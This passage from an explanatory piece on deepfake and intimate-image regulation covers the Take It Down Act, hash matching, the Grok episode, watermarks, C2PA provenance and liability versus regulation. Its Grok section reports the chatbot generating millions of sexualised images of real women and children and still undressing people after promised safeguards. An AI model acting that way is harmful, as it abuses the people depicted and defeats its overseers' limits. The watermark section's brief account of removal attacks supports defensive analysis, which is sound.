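The Take It Down Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to report intimate images. After a valid report, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

For a popular post, 48 hours is a long time. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the rate at which people view a picture halves every six hours. The share of all its views that occur before removal after t hours is

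1 − 2^(−t/6)

The figure is 99.6% after 48 hours and 21% after two hours. A shorter deadline would help victims more but leave moderators less time to spot false reports. Someone could use a false report to remove a news photograph or another lawful picture, and civil-liberties groups have criticised the Act for lacking stronger protection against this.

Platforms can match hashes so that victims don't have to report every copy of a picture. Software reduces the picture to a short code, called a hash, and similar pictures produce similar hashes. The victim can calculate the hash on her own phone and send only that, so nobody at the platform has to see the picture. The platform then compares the hash of each new upload with its list. This works well against copies but not against a second fake nude made from a different photograph, because the second fake has a different hash.

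In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such duties have the most effect on large platforms with a reputation and revenue to protect. Sky TG24's *Chiusi per abusi e violenze, i gruppi Telegram riaprono in due giorni* (2026) reports that four Italian Telegram groups for sharing intimate images without consent, which had over 22,000 active accounts, closed after press coverage but were back within days.

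### Grok in January 2026

The Grok episode tested most of these rules at once, as well as the blunter measure of blocking a tool nationwide. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X. People could use it through an app, a website or its account on X, which posted the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to alter photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or show them in sexual poses.

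*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

Three groups estimated how many of the Grok images were sexual. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes the work of AI Forensics, a European research group. Conger and colleagues give the figures from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

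| Estimate by | Dates of the images | Material examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; 81% of these people appeared to be women |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

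CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok made about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images it produced in the period. Sampling error could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate also depends on uncertain judgements, by people or software, about whether each person looked like a child. CCDH counted swimwear as sexual and did not require evidence that the person objected, so some of the three million images may have been legal. Even the lowest estimate is very large. For comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

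Nudify apps already existed, but Grok was built into a major social network and published each picture where the woman's friends and employer could see it. X had done little to prepare. EU law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three risk reports mentioned Grok. One had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

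On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but the British government objected that X had turned unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer produce, for any user, pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) says the promise applied only where such images are illegal.

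After that, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, so public output fell, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the changes did not cover the separate app, which reportedly still undressed real people. In tests that Reuters published in early February, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, sometimes after reporters had said the person shown did not consent. Nobody outside the company could count the images people made in private.

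Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* mentions both blocks. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised better safeguards.

The blocks were easy to get around. Malaysian internet providers stopped looking up the address of Grok's website, but users could switch to a foreign look-up service or use a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. Malaysia also had not blocked X, and days later The Guardian found that Grok's account on X was still replying to Malaysian users.

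The timing also makes it hard to credit the blocks with the drop in images. X had restricted the feature to paying users before Indonesia acted. It restricted the feature more broadly after both blocks, but by then it also faced a British investigation and public anger in several countries. The blocks probably added to the pressure, and the two governments received promises in return for lifting them. While the blocks lasted, people who used Grok for homework or translation had to find a workaround or another chatbot.

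Such a block gives a government leverage over a company that wants to return to the market. An anonymous nudify operator has less reason to negotiate because he can move to a new web address. Indonesia also could not have blocked a generator that people had already downloaded.

The formal investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a case on 12 January. By 15 January, Ofcom (2026) had welcomed X's changes but was still investigating. According to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site or payment companies withdraw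 their services.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, so Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, where each user talks only to the chatbot. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not closed it. The EU's investigation was still pending in early December.

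Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new bans when it hasn't enforced its existing rules. Her case is strong for X because the platform already had a duty to assess risks. But that duty applies only to very large platforms, so it would not have covered most nudify sites directly.

### How watermarks work

Labelling laws apply to the generated file. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to add a machine-readable mark to the output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, after lawmakers cut the grace period from six months to three, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays*. Businesses that publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is one, though the duties are lighter for obvious art and satire.

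China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on many kinds of AI-generated content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the company whose service generated it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

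A label in the file's data disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. One common kind works like this:

1. The developer chooses a secret sequence of ones and zeros, for example 48 of them.
2. The generator makes tiny changes across the whole picture that encode the sequence. People can't see the changes.
3. A detector reads 48 ones and zeros back from a picture and counts how many match the secret sequence.
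4. If enough of them match, the detector reports a watermark.

An ordinary photograph matches each digit about half the time, by luck. The chance that it matches at least m of n digits is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, summed from i = m to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i digits out of n. If the detector requires 41 matches out of 48, only about one unmarked photograph in 3.2 million will set it off. A marked picture can lose up to seven digits to cropping or compression and still pass.

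Watermarking generated images can work very well against ordinary editing. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues cropped watermarked images to a tenth of their content and still detected over 90% of them, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

Attackers can also remove watermarks deliberately. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding noise to a marked picture and having a generative model clean it up removed 93–99% of the watermarks of one well-known type, while leaving the picture looking nearly the same. Older attacks removed at most 3%. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked several types of watermark without knowing how any of them worked, and cut detection of the most resistant type to 43%.

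### Signed provenance records

A provenance record says where a file came from. Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others support a shared standard for such records, known as C2PA:

1. The camera or generator calculates a code from the file that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record of the tool, the date and whether AI made the picture.
3. It signs the code and the record with a secret key, much as a notary stamps a document.
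4. The viewer's software uses a matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the code to see whether the picture has changed.
5. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed entry describing the edit.

Forging a signature without the secret key is practically impossible, so these records can help a newspaper prove that its photograph is genuine. But the records are easy to remove, and platforms often remove them when processing an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. The same month, the news site Indicator, where Mantzarlis publishes, posted 516 pieces of AI content on several platforms and found that the platforms labelled only about 30% correctly. The companies responsible had promised to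 label such content, and regulators could fix many of these failures.

### Generators without marks

A watermarking rule cannot do much about a generator whose maker ignores it, because detectors look for a particular watermark and the generator's outputs won't have one. The first Stable Diffusion came with a watermark, but anyone who downloaded the code could switch it off by disabling one line. Developers can instead build the watermark into the model's weights, as Fernandez and colleagues did, but anyone with a copy of the weights can remove it by fine-tuning.

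Other software tries to recognise generated media from traces such as odd textures, and needs no cooperation from the generator's developer. It often fails on generators it wasn't trained on. Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024 and found that a standard measure of accuracy was 45–50% lower than on older tests.

Labels can help identify generated pictures, but a missing label does not prove that a picture is real. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 pictures online are generated, 60% of those come from companies that add watermarks, and 80% of the watermarks survive. Software will find 96 of the 200. Of the 904 pictures without a detected watermark, 104 are still fake, or about 12%, compared with 20% of the original 1,000. People may nevertheless take a missing label as proof that a picture is real. In an experiment on news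 headlines, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false stories made people more inclined to believe the false stories without warnings.

Watermark detection works less well against deliberate deception, because fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If only 10% of their fakes came from companies that watermark, the software would find 8% of all their fakes. Labels are more useful for pictures that might mislead people by accident, and for honest photographers, who have good reason to keep the provenance record attached.

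### Harm that comes before the law

Regulating uses has the advantage of placing little burden on lawful users. A law against fake nudes doesn't prevent an architect from generating pictures of a house, and a law against fraud doesn't take a synthetic voice away from a patient who can no longer speak. An access restriction that prevented the same crimes would affect millions of such people.

Most of these laws act too late. Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that removing content "after the harm is done" was "not nearly enough". The threat of punishment can still prevent harm if offenders expect to get caught. But a gang that hopes to make £50,000 from a scam and sees a 1% chance of arrest would be deterred only by a penalty as bad as losing £5 million, and few gangs operating from another country will fear that.

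The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that making people pay for harm afterwards works badly if they can't afford to pay or are likely to escape being sued. It works better when they know more about the risk than officials do, and it saves money because courts only get involved after something goes wrong.

X can pay a large fine and has offices that regulators can visit, so rules on its conduct can work if officials enforce them without waiting for another scandal. The operator of a nudify app may be able to pay a fine but is hard to find. Someone who uses a model to start an epidemic could never compensate the victims and may not care about prison. By the time officials can apply a law that punishes such an attack, the law has already failed to prevent the harm.

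Supporters of regulating uses can reply that such cases are few. Most people never ask a model for anything close to a pathogen design or an attack on a power grid, so a government could restrict those abilities and leave the rest to ordinary law. Anthropic's filters for Fable already do something similar by sending most biology requests to an older model, while everyone keeps access to Fable's other abilities. Critics can object that officials would still have to assess models for dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them, which regulating only uses would avoid.

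Sexual images complicate the division between grave and ordinary harm. Governments prohibit making any child sexual abuse material, yet they don't want to license every image generator. The EU's ban offers a way to deal with this by requiring safeguards from providers without limiting who can be a customer. The same rule could work for other abilities that have no lawful use. It is much harder to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.
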